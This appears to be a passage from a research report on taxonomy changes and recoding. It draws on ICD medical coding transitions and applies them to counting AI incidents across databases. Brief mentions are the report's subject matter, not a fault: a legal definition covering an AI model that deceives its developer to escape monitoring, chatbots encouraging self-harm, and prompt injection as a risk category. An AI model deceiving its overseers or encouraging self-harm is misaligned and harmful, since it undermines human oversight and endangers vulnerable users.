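Caskey, Boyd and colleagues put each old code in one of five groups. A code may have one equivalent new code, split into several new codes, merge with other old codes into one, or have no translation. The rest are "convoluted", meaning that they have more complex links to and from the new codes. If an old code leads to two new ones, and one of those also leads back to a different old code, no simple rule will keep the first code's data series intact. Cases like spotting in pregnancy can produce such patterns,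 and more than 60% of obstetrics codes are convoluted, compared with less than 10% in haematology.

Among the codes that internists used in the same Illinois data, 25% were convoluted and 34% had an equivalent. The 34% is far above the 5% that Ellis and colleagues cite, but it covers only the codes used in one branch of medicine, while the 5% covers the whole taxonomy. The two figures may also be based on different definitions of a one-to-one match. Anyone quoting such a percentage for an AI mapping should say which categories it includes and what counts as a match.

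Four internists then examined 295 codes to see whether the mappings made clinical sense, and found problems with 43%. For example, "pain in joint involving multiple sites" maps to pain in one unspecified joint. Most of the 295 were convoluted codes in frequent use, so the share for all codes is presumably lower. The doctors also found the task hard, and their agreement before discussion had a kappa of only 0.55.

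A tangled mapping between old and new codes is a sign that counts may change, but it doesn't show by how much. A code with a tangled mapping may be so rare that nobody notices the change, and doctors may use two codes quite differently even when the link between them is simple. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect from the counts themselves.

### Measuring a break at the switch

Ellis and colleagues used insurance claims from January 2010 to December 2017 for privately insured people under 65. The data covered at least 18.4 million people in every month and contained 3.4 billion diagnoses. The switch to ICD-10-CM was almost complete immediately, with 99.8% of diagnoses using the new codes in October 2015.

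Few people analyse 71,486 codes individually, so insurers and researchers use grouping systems that sort them into a manageable number of categories. The designers of each system had to decide where to put the new codes. Ellis and colleagues tested three of these systems. The World Health Organization's chapters are very broad categories, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and the study used 19 of them. The government uses the HHS-HCC system, which has 127 categories, to move money between insurers according to how sick their members are. The AHRQ-CCS system, from a federal research agency, had 282 usable categories and is common in research.

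For each category they calculated the share of people who had at least one such diagnosis in a given month. They then fitted an interrupted time series, a model that allows a straight trend to jump and to change slope at a known date:

rate in month t = a + b × t + c × S + d × S × m + seasonal adjustment

Here S is 0 before October 2015 and 1 from then on, and m is the number of months since the switch. The old trend has level a and slope b, c is the jump at the switch, and d is the change in slope afterwards. Ellis and colleagues expressed the changes as percentages of the rate in September 2015 and counted a change of 20% or more as large.

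| Change after the switch | 19 WHO chapters | 127 HHS-HCC categories | 282 AHRQ-CCS categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 20% or more | 0 | 20 (16%) | 46 (16%) |
| Large change in trend | 0 | 12 (9%) | 27 (10%) |
| Combined change of 20% or more by the end of 2017 | 0 | 30 (24%) | 61 (22%) |
| Combined change of 50% or more by the end of 2017 | 0 | 12 (9%) | 28 (10%) |
| Any detectable break | 11 (58%) | 74 (58%) | 165 (59%) |

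The share of categories with some detectable break was almost the same in all three systems, but the size of the breaks differed. When a diagnosis moves from one kind of heart disease to another, the total for the circulatory chapter stays the same, but the counts in two finer categories change. Broad categories are therefore safer for following a trend across a change of codes, but they often can't answer more specific questions. A health department that wants to know whether heart attacks are rising gets little help from a stable total for all circulatory disease.

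The method assumes that, without the new codes, each trend would have continued as before. This is plausible because the age, sex and insurance type of the people in the data hardly changed in October 2015, and neither did the share with any diagnosis. Dozens of diseases are also unlikely to have suddenly become more or less common in the same month. Ellis and colleagues warn that a straight-line model can show a break where a trend was only curved. Their results also may not hold for older people or for public insurance, where doctors can have stronger financial reasons to record certain diagnoses.

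### Heart attacks, diabetes and childbirth

In the HHS-HCC system, the recorded rate of heart attacks rose by 131.5% in October 2015, from 0.88 to about 2.0 per 10,000 people a month. There was no meaningful change in the AHRQ-CCS system, which sorted the same claims.

The explanation is that HHS-HCC began counting non-STEMI heart attacks as heart attacks in 2015, while AHRQ-CCS had counted them all along. Non-STEMI heart attacks are those that don't produce a particular pattern on an electrocardiogram, and those that do are called STEMI. In the same month, HHS-HCC's neighbouring category of unstable angina and other acute heart disease fell by 31.6%. That is about 0.9 fewer people per 10,000, compared with about 1.2 more with heart attacks, which suggests that many of the additional heart attacks had previously been counted in the neighbouring category.

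So the jump came from a second mapping, from codes to groups, and not from doctors' diagnoses. ICD-10-CM alone was not enough to cause it, since AHRQ-CCS grouped the same new codes without a jump. Somebody who examined only the links between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM would not have found it.

Diabetes changed for a different reason. In HHS-HCC, diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% and diabetes without complications fell by 19.1%. The second category was much larger to begin with, so the absolute changes were similar. Per 10,000 people, the first gained about 25 and the second lost about 22. Under ICD-9-CM, a doctor could record diabetes and low blood sugar as two separate codes, and the system would not necessarily connect them. ICD-10-CM has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, which HHS-HCC treats as a complication. New codes of this sort explain most of the rise.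 The AHRQ-CCS categories for diabetes with and without complications did not change by much.

The rate of diabetes with chronic complications also kept climbing faster than before, by a further 23.7% over the next 26 months. This was partly because doctors were gradually starting to use codes that had no predecessor, such as those for diabetes caused by drugs. Many new codes for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, were likewise available from 2015 but rarely used until 2017. Users can take two years to adopt a new taxonomy, and a correction based on the first month would then be wrong by the second year.

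AHRQ-CCS was not always the steadier system. In its childbirth categories, "other complications of birth" fell by 58.8% and "other complications of pregnancy" rose by 66.6%. In HHS-HCC, completed pregnancies with complications fell by 54.5%, partly because the system stopped counting breech births and previous caesareans as complications. Rates of uncomplicated pregnancies were stable in both systems.

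### Tie-breaks, software and repaired code lists

Injuries show how much can depend on one program setting. The number of injury codes grew from about 2,600 to 43,000. In *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition*, Sebastião, Metzger and colleagues (2021) studied 274,439 hospital stays of adults aged 19 to 44 in 12 states. To measure injury severity, they used a free program that translates new codes back to old ones through the GEMs and then looks up a severity score.

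Some new codes have several old equivalents with different severities, so the program asks the user whether to take the lowest or the highest. The team also found that the public version didn't recognise many valid codes and gave those injuries a severity of zero. They repaired it and ran both versions. The table gives the estimated jump in each group's share of hospital stays at the switch, in percentage points:

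| Severity | Public version, lowest | Public version, highest | Repaired version, lowest | Repaired version, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | +9.9 | +7.3 | +4.0 | +1.2* |
| Moderate | −9.2 | −12.8 | −4.3 | −7.7 |
| Severe | −0.4* | +6.0 | +0.6* | +6.7 |

*Not statistically significant.

Severe injuries appear to rise by more than a third with the "highest" setting, from a starting share of about 18%, but don't rise at all with the "lowest" setting. The repair removed more than half of the false increase in mild injuries under the "lowest" setting, but no combination removed every break. Sebastião and colleagues recommend the "lowest" setting for studies of severe injuries, which is reasonable because it keeps that series continuous. But continuity is only indirect evidence that patients are classified correctly, because a rule can keep the total steady while putting the wrong patients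 in the category. Only rechecking individual records would reveal those errors.

Two of their other findings don't involve links between codes. The share of stays coded as assaults fell by 1.0 percentage point and the share coded as accidents rose by 1.1, after new guidelines required coders to treat an injury as accidental if nobody had recorded the intent. The share with no cause of injury coded also rose, by 3.7 points overall and 22.8 in Nevada. Hospitals don't need that field to get paid, and the new codes took longer to assign. A more detailed taxonomy can therefore yield less information if it leads people to leave fields blank.

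A better mapping can remove some of the breaks that a change of codes puts in a trend. *Trends in Severe Maternal Morbidity in the US* (Hirai, Owens and colleagues, 2022) examined life-threatening complications during childbirth in a national sample of 6 million deliveries from 2012 to 2019. An earlier study had found that the rate dropped by 6 per 10,000 deliveries when the codes changed. Hirai and colleagues rebuilt the lists of codes by mapping in both directions, adding 83 new codes and 23 old ones that earlier lists had missed and removing 27 that didn't fit. For the same years as the earlier study, the estimated break was then zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.1 to 4.1. Over the full period it was −3.2, which was not statistically significant but doesn't rule out a drop of 6. Deaths in hospital, which don't depend on diagnosis codes, showed no break.

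The overall rate combines 20 kinds of complication, and the rates of some of these still changed abruptly. The most common, a clotting disorder called disseminated intravascular coagulation, fell by 7.9 per 10,000 from a rate of about 28. Eclampsia, which involves seizures, rose by 4.3 per 10,000 and then gradually returned to its old level by 2019. The two complications whose codes mapped one-to-one had no detectable break, but neither did hysterectomy, whose codes mapped many-to-many. The type of mapping therefore helps predict where breaks will occur, but not reliably.

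A break in a trend can also mean that the old numbers were wrong. Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording*, followed eight groups of diagnoses in ten health systems with over 8 million members. Seven were stable or changed gradually. The eighth, psychosis other than schizophrenia, fell from 48 to 33 per 100,000 people a month, with the largest drop among people over 65.

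The researchers traced this to the software in which doctors type a few words and choose from a list of suggested diagnoses. At one health system with a large fall, 31 phrases had led to the old code for unspecified psychosis, including 11 that mentioned confusion and five that mentioned dementia. Under ICD-10-CM, only 16 of the 31 led to the corresponding new code, and phrases about confusion or dementia led to other codes or to none. At a system with a small fall, 13 of the 14 phrases that led to the old code had mentioned psychosis. Stewart and colleagues think that many confused elderly patients had been wrongly labelled psychotic before the switch. This is likely but not established, because they did not check the patients' records. If they are right, adjusting the new figures to match the old ones would bring the error back.

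### Double coding the same deaths

With an interrupted time series, researchers can only infer from timing that a change in codes caused a jump. Double coding, in which the same records are coded under both systems, measures the effect directly. The best American example comes from 1999, when death certificates moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10, sixteen years before hospitals and insurers changed their own codes.

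To prepare for this, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, or 80% of that year's total, and gave each an underlying cause under both versions. They then calculated a comparability ratio for each cause. Blood poisoning, for example, had 17,791 deaths under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10, so its ratio is 21,258 ÷ 17,791 = 1.195. Some of the others are further from 1:

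| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.554 | "Alzheimer's-type dementia" now counts as Alzheimer's |
| Cancer | 1.007 | Deaths gained from pneumonia roughly balance deaths lost to other causes |
| Heart disease | 0.986 | Cardiac arrest gives way to any more specific cause on the certificate |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 0.853 | Coders may no longer assume that a vehicle on a road had a motor |
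| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.698 | Pneumonia more often counts as a result of another disease |
| Chronic and unspecified bronchitis | 0.394 | Many cases moved to a new code for obstructive lung disease |

Pneumonia is the most instructive case for people who build mappings, because the category lost 30% of its deaths in the change to ICD-10 even though its meaning stayed the same. Its ICD-9 codes, 480–486, correspond neatly to J12–J18 in ICD-10, and a mapper comparing definitions would probably call them equal. But a death certificate often lists several conditions, and the rules for choosing the underlying one had changed. When a patient with cancer died of pneumonia, ICD-9 coders often had to choose pneumonia, while the ICD-10 rules favoured the cancer. AI incidents often fit several categories too, so two taxonomies with identical definitions could still give different counts if their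 coders follow different rules for choosing the main one.

The motor vehicle ratio soon rose to 0.975, because American officials decided that an accident on a highway or road could count as a motor vehicle accident after all. Errors in the coding software lowered the ratios for tuberculosis and viral hepatitis. A comparability ratio therefore measures the whole coding process, including its mistakes, and has to be recalculated when any part of that process changes.

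**Correcting a trend.** To compare 1998 with 1999, a researcher multiplies the old count by the ratio. In 1998, under ICD-9, there were 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia. In 1999, under ICD-10, there were 63,686, according to preliminary data. The apparent change is

(63,686 − 91,871) ÷ 91,871 = −30.7%

The corrected figure for 1998 is

91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144

and the change that remains is

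(63,686 − 64,144) ÷ 64,144 = −0.7%

Almost the whole decline in recorded pneumonia deaths was an artefact of the change of codes. Without double coding, people could have concluded that the United States had prevented nearly a third of its pneumonia deaths in a year.

**When a ratio goes out of date.** A ratio describes the mixture of records from which somebody calculated it. Nearly all the additional Alzheimer's deaths came from an old category called presenile dementia, and that category was growing much faster than Alzheimer's itself. In 1998, ICD-9 coders recorded 22,725 deaths from Alzheimer's and 15,672 from presenile dementia. Adding the two approximates the ICD-10 count, so the ratio for 1998 is about

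(22,725 + 15,672) ÷ 22,725 = 1.69

A researcher who used the 1996 ratio of 1.554 would get 35,306 deaths for 1998 instead of about 38,400. The missing 3,100 deaths would then look like a real increase in 1999. Anderson and colleagues thought the true ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9.

CDC, the US public health agency, advises that national ratios may not be appropriate for a single age group, race or sex, because groups differ in what they die of. A ratio also can't be used to recode individual deaths, because lowering the pneumonia total by 30% doesn't show which deaths belong under another cause.

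The total number of cancer deaths barely changed, but Anderson and colleagues describe substantial numbers of deaths moving into the category from pneumonia and others moving out of it to HIV and tumours of uncertain type. The new codes assigned 4.8% more deaths to chronic lung disease as a whole (a ratio of 1.048), but 60% fewer to bronchitis within it. A table of how many records moved from each old category to each new one would show these shifts, and anyone who codes the same records under both systems already has the data to make it.

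Double coding also has weaknesses. The 1996 sample wasn't random, because it left out most certificates that the software couldn't process, and these included many for rare and violent deaths. Double coding also can't show how people will use a new taxonomy day to day, for instance whether they will leave more fields blank or take two years to adopt a code. The two methods complement each other, but for the 2015 switch Hirai and colleagues could cite only a small double-coding study from two university hospitals. Researchers have mostly had to work out the effects afterwards.

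### The move to ICD-11

The World Health Organization presented ICD-11 in 2019, to take effect in 2022. According to Kusnoor and colleagues, it has nearly 55,000 codes for diseases, injuries and causes of death, compared with about 14,400 in the international version of ICD-10. They recommend identifying in advance the diseases whose trends the change is most likely to disrupt.

For most countries, the switch to ICD-11 will again be from a coarser taxonomy to a finer one, but the United States already has more than 70,000 codes in its own version of ICD-10. Unless it adds codes to ICD-11, as it did to the two previous revisions, some existing distinctions may have no single code in the new system. Old records would then be easier to translate than they were in 2015, but new records would be less detailed.

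### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

Medicine had advantages that AI taxonomies lack, because hospitals employ trained coders who follow national guidelines. Even these coders needed time to adjust to the new codes. Kusnoor and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average inpatient record took 43.7 minutes to code in October 2015 and 37.5 minutes by the following July. Labels on AI incidents often come from volunteers or from a program, as in the Grok case. Replacing the program could change the counts even if the taxonomy stayed the same, much as a list of suggested phrases changed the counts for psychosis.

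The medical codes also changed on one known date, which makes an interrupted time series possible. AI taxonomies mostly exist side by side, so two databases that use different taxonomies have no "before" and "after" to compare. When their counts differ, the cause may be the categories, the coders or the incidents each database collected.

A break in a trend is also easier to detect when the counts are large. At the average size of Ellis and colleagues' sample, 0.88 heart attacks per 10,000 people is about 1,900 people a month. Chance alone typically moves a count by roughly its square root, here about 44, or 2%, so a jump of 20% is obvious. If an AI category has ten incidents a month, chance typically moves the count by about three, or 30%, so a break of 20% would take a long time to detect.

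AI taxonomies also probably differ from one another more than ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM do. Those two are successive versions of one classification, share many conventions, and both sort diagnoses. A list of harms has much less in common with a list of causes or controls, so the share of categories with large breaks in a mapping between them could easily exceed the 16% that Ellis and colleagues found.

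Changing taxonomies is easier for AI incidents in one respect, because people can reread and reclassify every record in a database of a few thousand, which nobody could do with 3.4 billion diagnoses.

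## Recoding AI incident records and counting them

Mapping categories between databases can't add incidents that a database never included. Anyone comparing the number of privacy incidents in two databases first has to check what each counts as an incident and whether it counts a repeated failure once or many times.

### What counts as an incident

Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions behind three public collections and two laws:

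| Collection or law | What it admits | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Yes |
| OECD | An event in which an AI system leads, even indirectly, to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | No, the OECD's monitor lists possible dangers separately as "hazards" |
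| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and causes harm or could cause it | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of a developer by its own model | Only the deception |

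Suppose a delivery robot stops just short of a child. The AI Incident Database would accept the case, AIAAIC probably would too, and the OECD's monitor would list it as a hazard. Neither law would require a report. But California would require a developer to report a model that deceived it to escape monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the deception happened outside any test and materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

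An analyst can remove near misses before comparing two collections only if the records identify them. CSET's framework identifies them by separating harms that have occurred from harms that may occur later, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that only 214 of more than 750 incidents have CSET labels. In the OECD's monitor, the distinction depends on press coverage. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that an event takes the most common classification among its articles, so if two of three articles describe a danger and one describes actual harm, the event counts as a hazard.

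Reports filed under the two laws won't soon fill the gaps in public data. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the EU's law does not require authorities to pool or publish the reports, and California's does not require public disclosure. Public counts therefore rely mostly on news stories and capture sudden, dramatic harms reported in English better than slow or diffuse ones.

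### One incident or many

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or several, and how to count harm that one model does to many people. The answer can change a trend enormously. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where American users sought support. Different ways of counting gave these results:

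| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| Separate individual cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
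| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

Nearly all the growth in the second row comes from two entries about chatbots in general, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Removing duplicates and general stories reduces the OECD's 77 entries to three cases. The last two rows are rough estimates because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated OpenAI's figures to all chatbots. If they are about right, the share of these conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33% while every count of harm rose.

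Combining collections also creates duplicates. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They kept duplicates across the three, so a well-known incident can count three times. The OECD supplied 72% of the entries, so any percentage for the combined set mostly reflects the OECD's choices.

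Programs can group reports into incidents, but the result depends heavily on the grouping rule. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built *RiskNet*, a dataset that sorts 264,776 news reports, mainly in English and Chinese, into 54,386 incidents. Their program first checks whether two reports describe the same event. In an early trial, they chained these matches, so if one report matched a second and the second matched a third, all three became one incident. Errors added up along the chain, producing a single "incident" with more than 260,000 reports.

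They then required each new report to match every report already in the group. This rule instead splits some single incidents into several. In a test on reports grouped into 351 incidents in the reference data, it produced 476, or 36% too many. If it splits incidents at the same rate throughout the dataset, the true number of incidents is closer to 40,000 than to 54,386.

### How collections label their records

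The AI Incident Database deliberately has no single official taxonomy. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, published by the database, explains that reasonable people can have good reasons to classify an incident differently. The site therefore hosts CSET's taxonomy, GMF and the MIT taxonomies side by side, though Sidhu and colleagues note that none of them covers the whole database. Careful labelling by hand takes time. According to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and their work then goes through peer review. Having two independent classifications helps show how consistently people apply one taxonomy, but comparing two taxonomies requires records labelled under both.

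The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the entire AI Incident Database. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* calls the tracker a proof of concept. The model reads the raw reports and assigns categories from both MIT taxonomies, along with severity ratings based on CSET's. A program can also relabel every old record when a taxonomy changes, which would be a lot of work for volunteers.

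The disadvantage is that a new version of the program can also change the counts. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker classified 3% of incidents as "unacceptable" under the EU AI Act and 35% as "high risk". The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* now gives 5% and 26%. New incidents alone could explain the fall in the high-risk share only if the database grew by at least 35%, or by more if any of them were high risk. Otherwise, the program must have relabelled older records. The published shares don't show which happened.

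Little public evidence is available so far on the tracker's accuracy. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* claims that the program agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and says an article on this will follow. A pilot described in MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used ten incidents, one from each of MIT's seven domains plus a second from each of the three most common domains. Ten incidents are enough to reveal confusing categories but too few to measure accuracy. If the program matched the experts on eight of the ten, its true agreement rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%.

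In RiskNet's larger test, two experts labelled each of 2,285 incidents and a third settled disagreements. The two experts' kappa was 0.74, but they started from labels suggested by a language model, which probably raised their agreement. On incidents held back for testing, the program that labelled the full dataset agreed with the experts on timing in 94% of cases, on whether a human or an AI caused the harm in 80%, on intent in 78%, and on the EU risk level in only 54%. The MIT tracker uses a different program, but the 54% figure is a good reason to be cautious about its EU risk levels too.

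RiskNet's 93% accuracy on subdomains is less impressive than it looks, because it is an average over 25 yes-or-no decisions for each incident. If a typical incident belongs in one or two subdomains, a program that assigned none would score between 92% and 96%. RiskNet's F1 score, which doesn't count irrelevant categories correctly left out, is 0.58.

Agreement "as good as between two experts" can also be a low standard. Popchanovska and colleagues sorted the responses to incidents, such as an investigation or a lawsuit, into 32 subcategories, with up to five for each record. Two people independently labelled 300 records and chose exactly the same set for only 27% of them, although their kappa was fairly high at 0.76. The program's kappa was 0.84 with one person and 0.88 with the other. It is therefore about as reliable as a person for counting thousands of labels, but a single record is likely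 to have some labels that another careful reader would dispute.

### Splitting one category between two

Suppose a collection has 100 incidents in MIT's privacy subdomain, 2.1, and an analyst wants to translate them into a taxonomy that splits this subdomain into two categories. Category A covers leaks of personal information, and category B covers correct guesses about private matters. The mapping links 2.1 to both. Double coding shows that 70 incidents belong in A and 30 in B. The next year also has 100 incidents, but 40 belong in A and 60 in B.

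An analyst who has only the mapping and the old labels could use any of four rules:

| Rule | A, first year | B, first year | A, second year | B, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True count* | *70* | *30* | *40* | *60* |
| Put everything in A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Count everything in both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split equally | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split by the first year's double coding | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

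Putting every incident in A is simple and gives 70 of the first 100 the right label, but it leaves B empty. Putting every incident in both works well for searching, because anyone looking for leaks will find them all, but it makes the count misleading because 100 incidents become 200. An equal split keeps the total at 100 and is reasonable when nobody knows anything about the proportions.

The fourth rule gives the correct totals in the first year, but it doesn't show which incidents belong in A. If a program assigned the labels at random in the proportion 70 to 30, it would get 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them right on average. Putting everything in A would get 70% right, so the best rule for totals is not the best rule for individual records.

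In the second year, leaks fall by 43% and guesses double, but all four rules give the same figures as before. The split based on double coding is off by 30 incidents, while the uninformed equal split is off by 10. Fixed weights can also reverse the direction of a trend. If the second year had 150 incidents, still divided 40 to 60, the true number of leaks would be 60, a fall of 14%, but the fourth rule would give 105, a rise of 50%.

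An analyst who had treated all of 2.1 as leaks would use a comparability ratio to correct the count for A:

70 ÷ 100 = 0.70

Multiplying by this ratio is the same as using the fourth rule, so it has the same weakness. By the second year the correct ratio is 0.40. The ratio also has to include incidents that move into A from other categories. If 20 leaks had been recorded in a category for security failures, A would contain 90 incidents in the first year, and the ratio would be 0.90.

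**Information lost in a merger.** Merging A and B into 2.1 loses the distinction between them, and information theory measures this loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With shares of 70% and 30%, the loss per record is

−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7) − (0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.88 bits

For 100 records this comes to 88 bits, about the space needed to store an eleven-letter word. The loss rises to 0.97 bits per record when the split is 40 to 60. At 99 to 1 it is only 0.08, because a guess of A would nearly always be right. But bits measure how unpredictable a label is, not how important it is. If the one remaining incident was the only death, losing that label might matter more to a reader than losing all the others.

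**Reading the records again.** A person or program that rereads the incidents every year can detect the change, though errors will make it look smaller. Suppose a program labels 83% of the incidents in each category correctly. In the first year it counts

0.83 × 70 + 0.17 × 30 = 63 leaks

and in the second

0.83 × 40 + 0.17 × 60 = 43 leaks

A mediocre program reports a fall of 20 instead of 30, but this is still much better than fixed weights, which show no fall. Analysts who know the program's error rates can work backwards to the true counts.

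Lambros and Wilson (2026) do something similar in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which tests whether the list's ranking, based largely on a vote of practitioners, matches the record of incidents. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into the list's 20 candidate categories. The researchers then corrected each count for precision and recall. For example, if the models file 100 incidents in a category but only 13 belong there, and those 13 are half of all the incidents that do, the corrected count is 26.

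Precision varied from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, to 13% for weaknesses in vector databases. The corrections are only as reliable as the checks behind them, and all 323 dedicated checks of precision came from security databases, with none from the 342 incidents supplied by AIAAIC, which may be harder or easier for the program to classify. After correction, the plausible ranks for most categories span ten or more places, so the incident data can't establish much about the order of the list.

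### Comparing model cards, researchers' risks and incidents

The most ambitious use of recoding in this field is probably Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They asked whether developers and researchers worry about the harms that actually occur. For developers, they used model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from these cards. For researchers, they used the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, and for actual harms, 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. They put all three under MIT's seven domains and compared the shares. These are the results for five of the domains:

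| MIT domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Of the other two domains, discrimination accounts for 44% of developers' risks but 27% of incidents, and technical failure accounts for 37% of risks but 24% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation.

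Some of the differences could come from the recoding. People labelled the researchers' risks by hand, while GPT-4o labelled the model cards and the incidents. To test GPT-4o, Rao and colleagues also ran it on the researchers' risks, and its labels matched the hand labels in 83% of cases. Many of the disagreements were risks that GPT-4o put under malicious use (32) or misinformation (26) and people had put elsewhere. Researchers are said to overlook these two domains.

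If the test covered all 967 risks, those 32 are about 3% of the total. Using the program to label the researchers' risks could therefore have raised the share for malicious use from 17% to as much as 20%, compared with 22% for incidents, and the share for misinformation from 6% to almost 9%, compared with 13%. These are upper limits, because the program presumably also moved some risks out of both domains. Still, recoding could explain more than half of the gap in malicious use and over a third of the gap in misinformation.

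The program's labelling errors are unlikely to explain the other large differences. Socioeconomic and environmental harms receive 18% of researchers' attention but make up 4% of incidents, and the program's reported errors were not concentrated there. The same program labelled both the model cards and the incidents, so the gap in malicious use between model cards (4%) and incidents (22%) can't come from a difference between human and machine labels. The wording of the texts could explain part of it. One model card warns only that the model "outputs realistic faces". An incident report about the same ability would name a scammer and a victim, so the program could easily label it as malicious use.

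Rao and colleagues argue that many of the disagreements were not errors, because a risk can belong in several domains. They are probably right, but this weakens the comparison, because when a risk fits two domains and the labeller must pick one, each domain's share depends partly on the labeller's habits. The team also reviewed the labels in its finished catalogue and found fewer than 1% wrong, although an earlier check against people's labels had found 84% agreement on 50 risks. Reviewers tend to accept plausible labels, which may explain some of the difference.

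Two sets of incidents classified under the MIT taxonomy also show how much the shares can change for reasons other than blind spots. In RiskNet, 18% of incidents concern cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. In Rao and colleagues' version of the AI Incident Database, that category is almost empty, because fraud (15%) and disinformation and surveillance (7%) account for practically all of the 22% classed as malicious use. Security weaknesses in AI systems account for 9% of incidents in RiskNet and 1% in the other set. The two projects used different news sources, programs and rules for multiple labels, and nobody has separated the effects. Since two collections of real incidents can differ by about 18 points, a five-point gap between researchers and incidents looks like weak evidence of a blind spot.

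### Records that fit no category

Some records belong in neither A nor B, although the 100-incident example assumed that every record belongs in one of them. Lambros and Wilson's language models placed 2,394 of the 6,639 incidents, or 36%, outside all 20 categories. Many involved AI that isn't a language model, such as facial recognition that misidentified somebody. The OWASP list was never meant to cover such incidents, so leaving them out is correct.

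Incidents that fit no category are miscounted when a labeller has to choose one anyway. One classifier that Lambros and Wilson tested never uses the label "out of scope", although about 38% of the incidents in their hand-checked set should get it. It assigns all of those incidents to risk categories instead. Correcting for recall can't fix this, because the correction scales up the number of times a classifier uses a label, and here that number is zero.

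Rao and colleagues sorted the developers' risks in their catalogue under both the MIT taxonomy and an older one from Google DeepMind. The DeepMind taxonomy has no category for technical failures, so many of them ended up under "representation and toxicity", whose share was 62%. Under the MIT taxonomy, which has a category for them, the share for discrimination and toxicity was 44%. Anyone who read the two figures as a trend would see a large fall in concern about bias, though the risks are the same.

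A better approach is to set unmatched records aside and look for patterns among them. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) studied what could go wrong when AI agents do office work. A language model wrote 8,356 short scenarios based on descriptions of real jobs, and the researchers added 222 actual incidents and 11 failures from a test of AI agents. They tried to place each case in Li and colleagues' taxonomy of generative AI risks and marked it as unmatched if no category fit. They then turned recurring themes among the unmatched cases into new categories or subcategories. The main paper doesn't give the number of unmatched cases, although their share is the most direct measure of what an existing taxonomy misses.

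Even that share can give too optimistic a picture, because a taxonomy can have a place for nearly every record but put half of them in a category too broad to be informative. La Malfa and colleagues had 26 workers sort five scenarios each under three taxonomies and let them answer "no good fit", which hardly anyone did. The workers found a category for about 97% of the scenarios under the MIT taxonomy, but 52% of their choices went to a single broad domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The scenarios came from the method that produced the researchers' own taxonomy, so the test may have favoured that taxonomy. Still, anyone who reports the share of unmatched records should also report the share in the largest category.

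Records can also fit a taxonomy only in part. MIT's taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risks is drawn from 13 published frameworks. When Popchanovska and colleagues applied it to records of what organisations and others did after incidents, they had to add nine subcategories, and between 77% and 81% of the records in each collection needed at least one of them. Those figures overstate the gap, because some of the additions just divide existing categories more finely. The gap is clearer in the 34% to 45% of records that mention action by courts, police or regulators, which MIT's taxonomy doesn't treat as a separate kind of response. Its sources describe what a company can plan to do, which doesn't include legal action against it.

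### How many records to double code

The number of records to double code depends on how precisely somebody needs to know the split and on how many records there are. To estimate a share p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, an analyst who samples at random from a very large category needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

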